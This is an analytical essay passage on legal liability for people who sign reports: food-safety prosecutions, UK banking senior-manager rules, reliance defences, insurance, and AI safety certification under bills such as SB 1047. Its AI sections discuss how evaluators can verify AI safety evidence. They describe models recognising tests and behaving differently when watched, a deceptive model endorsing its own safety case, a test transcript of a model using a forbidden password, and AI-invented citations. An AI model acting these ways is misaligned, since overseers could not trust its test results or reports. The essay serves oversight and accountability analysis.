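The doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a small drug company in Buffalo, New York. A jury acquitted his company and convicted him, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. In 1975 the Court applied the doctrine to John Park, the president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. Neither man went to prison, but both were fined, Dotterweich $1,500 and Park $250.

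The case of Jack DeCoster and his son Peter was a harder test of the doctrine. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Officials estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating its contaminated eggs. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), investigators found manure piled to the rafters, rodents in the laying areas, and a safety plan that promised flock tests nobody had carried out. Tests of the barns and hens had come back positive increasingly often since 2006, yet the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. The DeCosters pleaded guilty. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

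The DeCosters appealed, arguing that it is unfair to imprison people for something they did not know about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies supported them. In a brief summarised on the Chamber's *United States v. DeCoster* page, they pointed out that the Supreme Court had approved only fines. The dissenting judge, Clarence Beam, agreed with the DeCosters. He stressed that the company was not legally required to follow the egg safety rules until July 2010, and that it had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs at great expense once the authorities alerted it.

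Judge Diana Murphy replied that the DeCosters were answering for their own failure rather than their employees' acts. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents. She reasoned that shoppers cannot inspect an egg for bacteria, so the law may expect unusual care from people who choose to run food companies. She also quoted a 1943 decision about another company president who went to prison over bad eggs. That decision held that having to prove guilty knowledge could make enforcement "difficult if not impossible".

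The court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Raymond Gruender voted with Murphy because the DeCosters had been negligent, but he thought that imprisoning officers solely for their subordinates' violations would raise serious constitutional concerns. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for strict liability than it first appears, because two of the three judges doubted that an executive should go to prison without any fault of his own.

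The reply to the fairness objection is convincing for the DeCosters, who had years of positive tests. It is much weaker for an officer deceived by a subordinate's perfect forgery. The doctrine lets officers defend themselves by showing they were "powerless" to prevent the violation, but the case law gives little guidance on whether a good enough deception makes an officer powerless.

The doctrine also applies without a signature. The DeCosters' positions were enough, so a legislature that only wants to make executives punishable does not need to require their signatures. A signature could have helped earlier, as it might have at Grenfell. Before attesting that the company had tested its flocks, Peter DeCoster would have had to ask for the test results, and there were none.

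### Reasonable steps in British finance

The United Kingdom chose a standard between knowledge and strict liability for people who run banks and other financial firms. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and later spread to most regulated firms. Each senior manager has a written *statement of responsibilities*. When the firm breaks a rule within her area, the regulator can penalise her if it proves that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had first legislated to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

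The written statement addresses the problem of many hands by recording in advance who is responsible for what. The reasonable-steps test is a negligence standard, so a manager who did her job properly is not blamed even if the bank fails.

The regime's clearest test so far concerned an attestation. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers onto a new computer system. The move disrupted online banking, telephone banking, card payments and all 550 branches. SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the system with the help of many outside suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible under his written statement for the bank's IT and its relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish business before joining TSB.

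About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system was ready. It noted that some tests were unfinished and referred to confirmations it had received, or expected to receive, from its most important suppliers. Abarca then signed an attestation for the memo that recommended going ahead. In one paragraph, he stated that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its letter could be relied on, without explaining why. He did not attach the letter, and TSB's board never saw it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) found that the letter and the suppliers' confirmations were partly statements of "good intention or expectation" rather than fact. The suppliers had included caveats, and Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined their statements critically. SABIS had also had problems with each of the smaller launches before the main one,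 which should have prompted TSB to reassess SABIS.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had already fined TSB £18.9 million when it fined Abarca £81,620, after a discount for settling. The PRA did not accuse him of lying, and it acknowledged he had been instrumental in postponing the move in 2017, when the system was plainly not ready. If liability had required him to know his statement was false, he would probably have faced no penalty.

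Penalties of this kind are uncommon. Abarca's was the first for breaching the conduct rules specific to senior managers, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, and it came seven years after the regime began. O'Connor, writing for a legal publisher, called it a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual. That same year, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, decided to fine and ban Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for recklessly approving a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million. Staley's case was easier to prove in one respect, because the letter concerned his own life and he did not need a subordinate to tell him whether it was true.

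As with the SEC's certification cases, the small number of penalties does not show whether managers now behave better or their failures are hard for regulators to prove.

The UK government is now loosening the regime. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out the aim it shares with the regulators of halving the burden on firms. The government plans to remove the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the statute and leave them to the regulators' rules. A few respondents to its consultation worried that without a statutory duty to write responsibilities down, firms would let them become unclear. Firms will be able to appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The government will also remove from the statute the certification half of the regime, which requires firms to certify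 every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Several firms that responded to the consultation said this certificate had become a formality.

The FCA made its first rule changes in April 2026. In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The consultation runs until 22 January 2027. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year but admits that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that unsuitable people could get in if firms vet their own appointees. The necessary legislation, the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), was still in the House of Commons in late November.

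All of these plans would keep senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps, including for managers whom the regulators no longer approve in advance. Any change to the statement of responsibilities would matter, however, because Abarca could not claim that supervising SABIS was someone else's job when his own statement assigned it to him.

### When trusting someone else is a defence

Relying on someone else's summary is a nearly complete defence to a crime that requires knowledge, since a signer who honestly believed a false summary did not know it was false. Reliance is no defence to strict liability. Under fault standards between these two, the defence depends on whether the signer had good reason to trust the person they relied on, and the legal test varies with who that person was.

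US securities law is unusually exact about when a signer may rely on experts. When a company sells new shares or bonds to the public, the officers and directors who sign the offering document can be liable for errors in it. To avoid liability for the ordinary parts, a signer must show that he investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what he signed. For the parts that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, he does not have to investigate. He must show only that he did not believe they were untrue and had no reasonable grounds to believe they were. *Expanding Chief Officers' Liability and the Promise to Raise Investor Confidence* (2004) recounts how the officers and directors of the toy maker Worlds of Wonder escaped liability this way in 1994. Its prediction that the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates would end such escapes was optimistic, because the Act left this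 defence in place and the new certificate on the contents of the report covers only what the officer knows.

A signer can also rely on a system. The same article describes a 2001 case in which a federal appeals court held that directors accused of poor supervision could avoid liability by showing they had tried in good faith to set up an adequate system for gathering and reporting information. The EU's Qualified Person has a harder task because she needs continuing assurance that her reliance is well founded, and a system that was adequate when it was approved may have since stopped working.

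A signer's reliance on subordinates is the easiest kind of reliance to undermine. Park told the jury that he had delegated warehouse hygiene to dependable people, and in a company with tens of thousands of employees he could hardly have done otherwise. But the Food and Drug Administration had already written to him about similar conditions at another Acme warehouse, in Philadelphia. In the Supreme Court's view, this put him on notice that he could not rely on his system of delegation. The first failure might have been bad luck, but he then had to find out whether the same people were failing elsewhere.

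An unusually good figure can also be a warning. WorldCom reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on renting telephone lines than its main competitors did, because it was hiding part of that cost. The banks that sold its bonds argued that they were entitled to trust the audited accounts. In 2004 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against them, ruling that a jury could find the gap suspicious enough to require investigation.

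The vice-president in the battery case can reasonably trust a competent test manager who has reported failures before. His interest in the launch date is a reason to check more carefully, though nearly everyone in the company shares it. The number 49 is a stronger warning because it contradicts the plan, which she has. She loses her defence once she has seen both numbers, and under a negligence standard she loses it even if she did not bother to look. But if the manager also altered the plan, he has removed the discrepancy that would have warned her, so his more skilful deception gives her a better defence even though the customers are no safer.

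### How honest signers produce a false report

TSB's board received a misleading assurance without any signer having to lie, as in the pump maker example. The suppliers' caveats were left out as information passed up to the board, and an expectation was reported as a fact.

Small doubts also add up when nobody counts them. Suppose that ten suppliers are each 95 per cent sure of being ready, and that their problems are unrelated. Each can sign in good conscience. The chance that all ten will be ready is

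0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so an executive who collects ten honest confirmations and signs that everything is ready has about a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

Extra signatures can create a false sense of safety in another way. Suppose that four people sign the battery report in turn, and that anyone who examined the test records would notice the missing battery 80 per cent of the time. If all four examine the records independently, the chance that they all miss it is

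0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 16 in 10,000. If only the first signer examines the records, and the other three check that the person below has signed, the chance is 0.2, or 2,000 in 10,000. The report carries four signatures either way, and a reader cannot tell which kind they are. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, because people who work in the same office with the same records tend to miss the same things.

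The remedy is for someone higher up to go back to the evidence, at least in places. Linklaters concluded from Abarca's case that a senior manager may trust other people's statements but should also verify them, and should attach the underlying confirmations to her own. She also has to check the right records. If the vice-president picks five of the 49 results in the report and asks for the raw data, all five will be genuine, however often she repeats the check. To find out that a result is missing, she has to start from the stock record, which shows that the laboratory took 50 batteries from the warehouse.

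### Indemnities and insurance

Even when a court or regulator holds a signer liable, someone else may pay. Many companies promise their officers an *indemnity*, which covers legal costs and often any settlement. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allows this if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. The vice-president who failed to compare two documents would probably qualify, but the one who ordered the deletion would not.

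Companies also buy *directors' and officers' insurance*, which can pay when the company is bankrupt or legally barred from doing so. The policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only once a court has made a final finding of it. An officer who settles without admitting anything may keep her cover, which is one reason so many cases end that way.

Insurance weakens the standards that are supposed to make people careful. A negligence rule gives the vice-president a reason to read the test plan, because she might have to pay if she doesn't, and insurance removes most of that reason. But without cover, capable people might refuse jobs that require a signature, or take them and refuse to sign anything uncertain. Victims are also more likely to be compensated by an insurer than from an engineer's savings. An insurer could even make companies safer by charging more where the records are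 poor, though it would need to know a good deal about batteries to do this well.

Regulators have tried to make individuals pay some penalties themselves. The SEC normally makes people who settle with it promise not to recover their civil penalties from an employer or insurer. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that a company cannot indemnify its executives for bonuses they must repay under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. British financial firms may not pay regulators' fines for their managers or insure them against those fines, although insurance can still cover the managers' legal fees. Abarca therefore presumably paid his £81,620 fine himself, and TSB paid its own much larger fine.

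Very large awards have a different limit, because raising a penalty beyond everything the signer owns adds no deterrence. After the 2009 judgment, Scrushy's lawyers said he did not have $2.88 billion, according to JURIST. Prison and a ban from the profession do not have this limit, and no employer or insurer can bear them for the signer.

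## What a person can verify in machine-generated safety data

The vice-president in the battery example could have caught the missing result by comparing two numbers. There were only 50 batteries, and people had written everything she read. An AI developer may run tens of thousands of safety tests and use software for much of the testing, marking and writing-up. If a test manager hides a fire, the signer can question him and a court can punish him, but a program can make the same mistake 20,000 times without anyone having lied.

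### Four kinds of machine-generated data

Software that records a measurement is the easiest to check because a person can compare its record with something outside the software. An engineer who doubts a temperature log can put a second thermometer in the dryer. For an AI model, similar records include the number of tests run and the version of the model tested. Staff can compute a *hash* of the model, a short code derived from its file, at testing and again at release. If anyone alters the model in between, the two codes will differ, and a signer can see this without knowing how the model works.

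She does need access to the records, which the subpostmasters who ran British post office branches did not have. The Post Office's Horizon software kept each branch's accounts, and subpostmasters had to sign off its figures to keep trading. They were expected to pay any shortfall Horizon showed, but they could not see the data behind it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon, many for false accounting. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in the software could have caused such shortfalls.

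When a model grades results, the signer relies on a judgement instead of a measurement. The developer gives the grading model a written marking scheme and a transcript, the full record of a test conversation or task, and the model returns a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5.2 partly in this way. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test, and a score of 6 or more meant that recognising the test had affected something Mythos 5.2 did. A signer can read such a scheme and decide whether it measures what the report claims. She can also mark a few hundred transcripts herself, before seeing the judge's scores, and count the disagreements. But if neither she nor the scheme's writers have thought of some kind of misbehaviour, she and the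 judge will probably both miss it, as the laboratories missed the impurity in valsartan.

A model that writes the report can misstate sound results. Hale (2026), writing in TechRadar, describes a report on AI by the consultancy KPMG that contained hallucinations, which are plausible statements or references that a model has made up. Checking for them is tedious but takes little skill, because the signer only has to trace each figure and reference to its source. Omissions are harder to find, because the signer has to start from the raw results to notice, for example, that 20 tests failed and the summary discusses only 19.

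The least reliable evidence is what the model under test produces about itself, such as answers to questions about its behaviour or tests it wrote to evaluate itself. Two New York lawyers trusted a model in this way in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case summarised in Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. They cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented.

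Machine-generated safety evidence is still useful when it identifies problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risks from its own Claude models. People can check whether any gap Claude identifies in the argument is real, but the signer learns much less from Claude's approval, because a deceptive model would probably approve the argument too.

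One sentence in a safety report can depend on all four kinds of data, as in "The model attempted sabotage in 0.1 per cent of tests, always by accident". Software counted the tests, a grading model labelled the sabotage attempts, and another model may have drafted the sentence. The words "by accident" may come from the tested model's explanation.

### Reading 20,000 transcripts

Suppose a company runs 20,000 tests on a new model and asks its head of safety to sign a statement that the tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. Twenty of the transcripts do show dangerous behaviour, but nobody has noticed yet. In one, the model uses a password it had been told not to use. She needs five minutes to read a transcript, so reading them all would take 1,667 hours, most of a working year.

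She could read 50 chosen at random, which takes about four hours. Each dangerous transcript has a 50 in 20,000 chance of being in her sample, so the chance that all 20 escape her is about

(1 − 50 ÷ 20,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

She therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she reads 3,000, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − 3,000 ÷ 20,000)²⁰ = 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04,

and she finds at least one about 96 per cent of the time. But this takes 250 hours, more than six weeks of full-time reading.

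Most likely she reads 50, finds nothing and signs. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a random sample of *n* contains no cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 50 transcripts that limit is 6 per cent, so her result is consistent with as many as 1,200 dangerous transcripts in the full set. She could truthfully state that she read a random sample and found no dangerous behaviour, but the public would learn almost nothing from it.

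These calculations also assume that she recognises every dangerous transcript she reads. Only one in 1,000 of her transcripts is dangerous, and people often overlook things they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

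Now suppose that she has an independent grader, a model from another developer that reads all 20,000 transcripts and flags the suspicious ones. It catches 80 per cent of the dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones:

0.8 × 20 + 0.02 × 19,980 ≈ 16 + 400 = 416.

She can read all 416 flagged transcripts in about 35 hours. If she recognises the dangerous ones when she reads them, she will find 16 of the 20. The 3,000 random transcripts would have contained three on average, so reading the ones the grader flagged is a better use of her time.

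However, she is now also vouching for the grader, so she has to know that it catches 80 per cent of the dangerous transcripts. She can learn its false alarm rate by reading what it flags. The catch rate is harder to establish, because the dangerous transcripts the grader missed are among the 19,584 that she doesn't read. If she spends another 42 hours reading 500 of those, she has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the four dangerous ones.

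Instead, she could test the grader on 50 transcripts known to be dangerous. If it catches 40 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. That range holds only if the 50 resemble the dangerous transcripts among the 20,000. If her colleagues wrote them for the test, they may be easier to recognise.

If a second grading model had the same error rates but made unrelated mistakes, the two together would miss fewer than one of the 20 on average, and she would have to read about 810 transcripts. But models trained on similar text probably make some of the same mistakes.

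Outside evaluators can check some of this data for the person attesting to it, but they also depend on the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using its own access to the model and information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary of its findings, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. An Anthropic executive who relied on that summary would be relying partly on her own company's account.

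### When the model recognises a test

A random sample supports conclusions about the collection it came from, which in this example consists entirely of tests. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly at other times, none of the 20,000 transcripts contains the dangerous behaviour, and the head of safety would miss it even if she read every one.

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An inspector could not have discovered this by repeating the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

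Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. According to cheema, the judge model in Anthropic's late-2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 classified 43 per cent of the audit transcripts as containing a choice shaped by awareness of being tested. This does not show that Mythos behaves worse outside tests. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

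The equivalent of a road test would be to examine records of the model's real work. Some of these exist before public release if the company's staff use the model, but most come later, when a failure can already do harm. Until then, the head of safety can limit her statement to what happened "in the tests we ran" and disclose the problem. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

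### Automation bias

A person may not look for a machine's error even when she could find it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept machine output without checking it *automation bias*.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from about 82 to 46 per cent.

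Training people to use AI does not necessarily prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors.

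Both experiments included more errors than a good system would make, and neither put a real patient at risk. A Swedish trial suggests that a well-designed division of work between people and AI can improve on people alone. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which an AI model's risk score determined whether one or two did. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group, compared with 203 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings.

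There is also some evidence that accountability helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same benefit. This suggests that signers should attest to the accuracy of the results, since those who attest only that a review took place have less reason to look for errors.

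The head of safety may also get used to dismissing the grader's warnings, because about 400 of her 416 flagged transcripts are harmless. Airport security partly addresses this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine and recording how many they catch. A company could mix known dangerous transcripts into her pile in the same way to measure how well she reads them, which her signature does not show.

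### Lawyers and invented citations

Court filings are a natural test of whether having to sign makes people check. Lawyers in US courts must sign what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and similar rules in many states, the signature certifies that the legal arguments have a proper basis in law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers are trained to check citations and can delete bad ones. Finding out whether a case exists takes a few minutes, and reading it takes perhaps an hour. These checks are easier than the ones the head of safety would have to make.

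Invented citations keep appearing in legal filings. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It does not include fake citations that no court noticed.

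The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the database's US entries on 12 October and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of those 587 entries, about one in five. Among the 158 entries that list a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These sums include both fines and the other side's legal fees. Even so, a lawyer caught signing a filing with fake citations is much more likely to face a consequence than a chief executive who carelessly certifies a false quarterly report.

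Court penalties for false citations vary widely. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. Judge Choe-Groves (2026) warned a lawyer in August but declined to sanction him, citing his explanation and his appreciation of how serious the error was. Penalties also don't always prevent repeat offenses. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a Pennsylvania case in which a lawyer already sanctioned by the court over made-up cases was accused of citing another.

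An expert made this mistake in a Delaware case. Richard Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of an AI search tool, which he used to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). He left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. Rollo's corrected version removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements.

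In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Will (2026) wrote that a lawyer's signature on a filing is "not a procedural formality". She held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry to a paralegal or an AI program. Relying on subordinates was therefore no defence, though it can excuse a company officer who had good reason to trust them. In November the court fined Rollo $2,500, to be paid personally, according to InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026). It spared his firm, which had rules on using AI and had trained more than 200 staff. Rollo could have opened the cases and read them, so he was not what some scholars call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine he could not control.

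Some judges consider how much opportunity a lawyer had to check a filing. In another Delaware dispute, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

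The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. When Robert interviewed him halfway through the fourth, he had logged 117. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. He is probably right about the cause, since lawyers had to sign their filings during both the rise and the fall. But publicity about sanctions may also have made some lawyers more careful.

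Better tools could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that specialised legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. A lawyer using such a tool soon learns to check it, but if the tool is wrong only once in 1,000 citations, she may go a year without finding an error and stop checking.

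The duty to sign may still prevent some fake citations, but nobody can say how many, because courts don't hear about the fakes that lawyers find and delete before filing. Invented references are also a serious problem in science, where authors do not certify their references to a court. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The figures for lawyers and scientists are not comparable enough to show which group is more careful.

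Lawyers have an incentive to be careful that scientists mostly lack, because their opponents are paid to find their mistakes. Rollo's opponents found the mistakes in five days. No one is paid to check an AI company's 20,000 transcripts on the public's behalf, and the company might not let anyone outside see them.

### Draft Annex 22: limiting the machine

European medicines regulators have proposed restricting which AI models companies may use, so that the people who rely on the models can test them. On 7 July 2025, the EU and an international group of medicines inspectorates published a draft Annex 22 on AI for their guides to good manufacturing practice, which already include Annex 16 on batch release. The consultation ran until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

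The draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft* explains that these models must be *static*, meaning they stop learning once in use, and *deterministic*, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A camera system that accepts or rejects each tablet, Scilife's example, could meet both conditions. The draft bars generative AI, including large language models such as ChatGPT, from critical applications.

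Suppose a factory wants to use such a camera to find cracked tablets. It sets aside photographs the system's developers have never seen, some showing cracks, and measures how many cracks the camera finds and how many sound tablets it rejects. Under the draft, the camera must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Because the model is static, the result remains valid until the factory changes the model or the tablets change. An inspector can rerun the test on the same photographs and should get identical answers.

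Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that language models fit these requirements badly. A manufacturer that does not know what the developer trained a model on cannot prove that the training data excluded the test questions. The model's explanation of an answer may be a justification produced after the fact. The probabilities the model calculates do not measure how likely its statements are to be true.

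A deterministic model can still be consistently wrong. If it misses a hairline crack in a photograph, it will miss the crack every time it analyzes that photograph. A language model whose answers vary can also be tested, by running each question many times and counting the errors. If it finds more faults than the permitted alternative, excluding it makes the medicine less safe. The best argument for the limits is that they give the manufacturer and the inspector evidence both can reproduce.

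For less critical tasks, the draft allows generative AI if staff with suitable qualifications and training check that its output is fit for purpose, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. A company may also test a permitted model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. It must then keep records of that person's review, which may have to cover every output, and monitor the reviewer's performance as it would for any other manual process. This monitoring is the draft's main protection against automation bias, because the records of a reviewer who approves everything unread would look much like those of a careful one.

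In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to draft specifications and manufacturing records without adequate human review, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The agency could act without a special rule on AI because manufacturers are already responsible for their records.

The European limits may be dropped. Responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence. The first topic in the agency's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how regulators might permit models that adapt or give variable answers, with a speaker from the drug industry's European federation. The drafting group discussed the evidence in private on the second day, and the agency expects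 to produce a report.

The workshop did not change the text, so the draft still excludes generative AI, as Scilife notes. The annex had not been adopted by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, so companies do not yet have to follow it. At a meeting with industry in February 2026, regulators warned that very detailed rules on AI might not be feasible and that companies were ultimately responsible for complying (European Medicines Agency, 2026). If the final version allows language models in critical uses, a Qualified Person who relies on one will need to know how many of the bad results it missed, just as the head of safety does with her grader.

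## Who must sign under AI safety laws and proposals

The head of safety in the example signed because her company asked her to. As of December 2026, no US state law on frontier AI (the most capable general models) requires anyone at a developer to sign the company's safety reports. California came close in 2024 with a bill that at one stage would have required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Since that bill failed, US legislators have mostly asked for a signature from the developer's outside auditor instead.

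| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | Who signs | Who pays for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | Replaced by later versions | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The officer, through a perjury charge, and the company |
| California SB 1047, final version | Vetoed | The same officer, and the lead auditor | Mainly the company |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody | The company |
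| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | The lead auditor | Mainly the company |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Not passed, since revised | The lead auditor and the lead partner of a licensed verifier | The company, while the verifier can lose its licence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with staggered start dates | A person the company chooses | The company |
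| English health software standards | In use | A registered clinician | The clinician, through professional discipline |

### SB 1047: from perjury to a compliance statement

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that later laws have copied. In the version of 8 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required an annual certificate of compliance from the developer, signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". That clause did not mention perjury. However, a developer could escape most of the bill's duties by concluding, before training, that a model would not be dangerous, and it had to certify the basis for that conclusion in a separate document, under penalty of perjury.

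Later in April 2024, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was amended to extend the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate. The 5 June version kept that provision and also required a certificate under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's commercial release. A developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could avoid a violation by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied.

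Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison. The prosecutor must normally prove that the person knew the statement was false, as with the criminal certificate under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Unlike the rule for that certificate, California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement by someone who does not know whether it is true as equivalent to a knowing lie, although an honest mistaken belief is a defence. A chief technology officer who had never looked at the test results could not safely have signed an unqualified statement that the company complied. The rule would have given officers less reason to stay ignorant, but it would also have encouraged them to fill their certificates with qualifications.

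Investors and start-up founders objected that the bill could send developers to prison. In an open letter that July, Wiener replied that perjury means deliberately lying to the government, not failing to foresee how somebody might misuse a model. He was right about the law, but in August he agreed to replace the criminal penalty with civil ones.

Meanwhile, the standard behind the certificate became looser, and each change made the certificate easier for an honest officer to sign and harder to prove false. In April, a developer claiming the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. By June it had to provide "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. The final text dropped the exemption and required every covered developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks.

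Both houses passed the final version of *SB 1047* at the end of August 2024. The senior officer still had to sign, but the document was now a "statement of compliance" addressed to the state's Attorney General. It had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent them. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the statement and the contact details of any third parties relied on.

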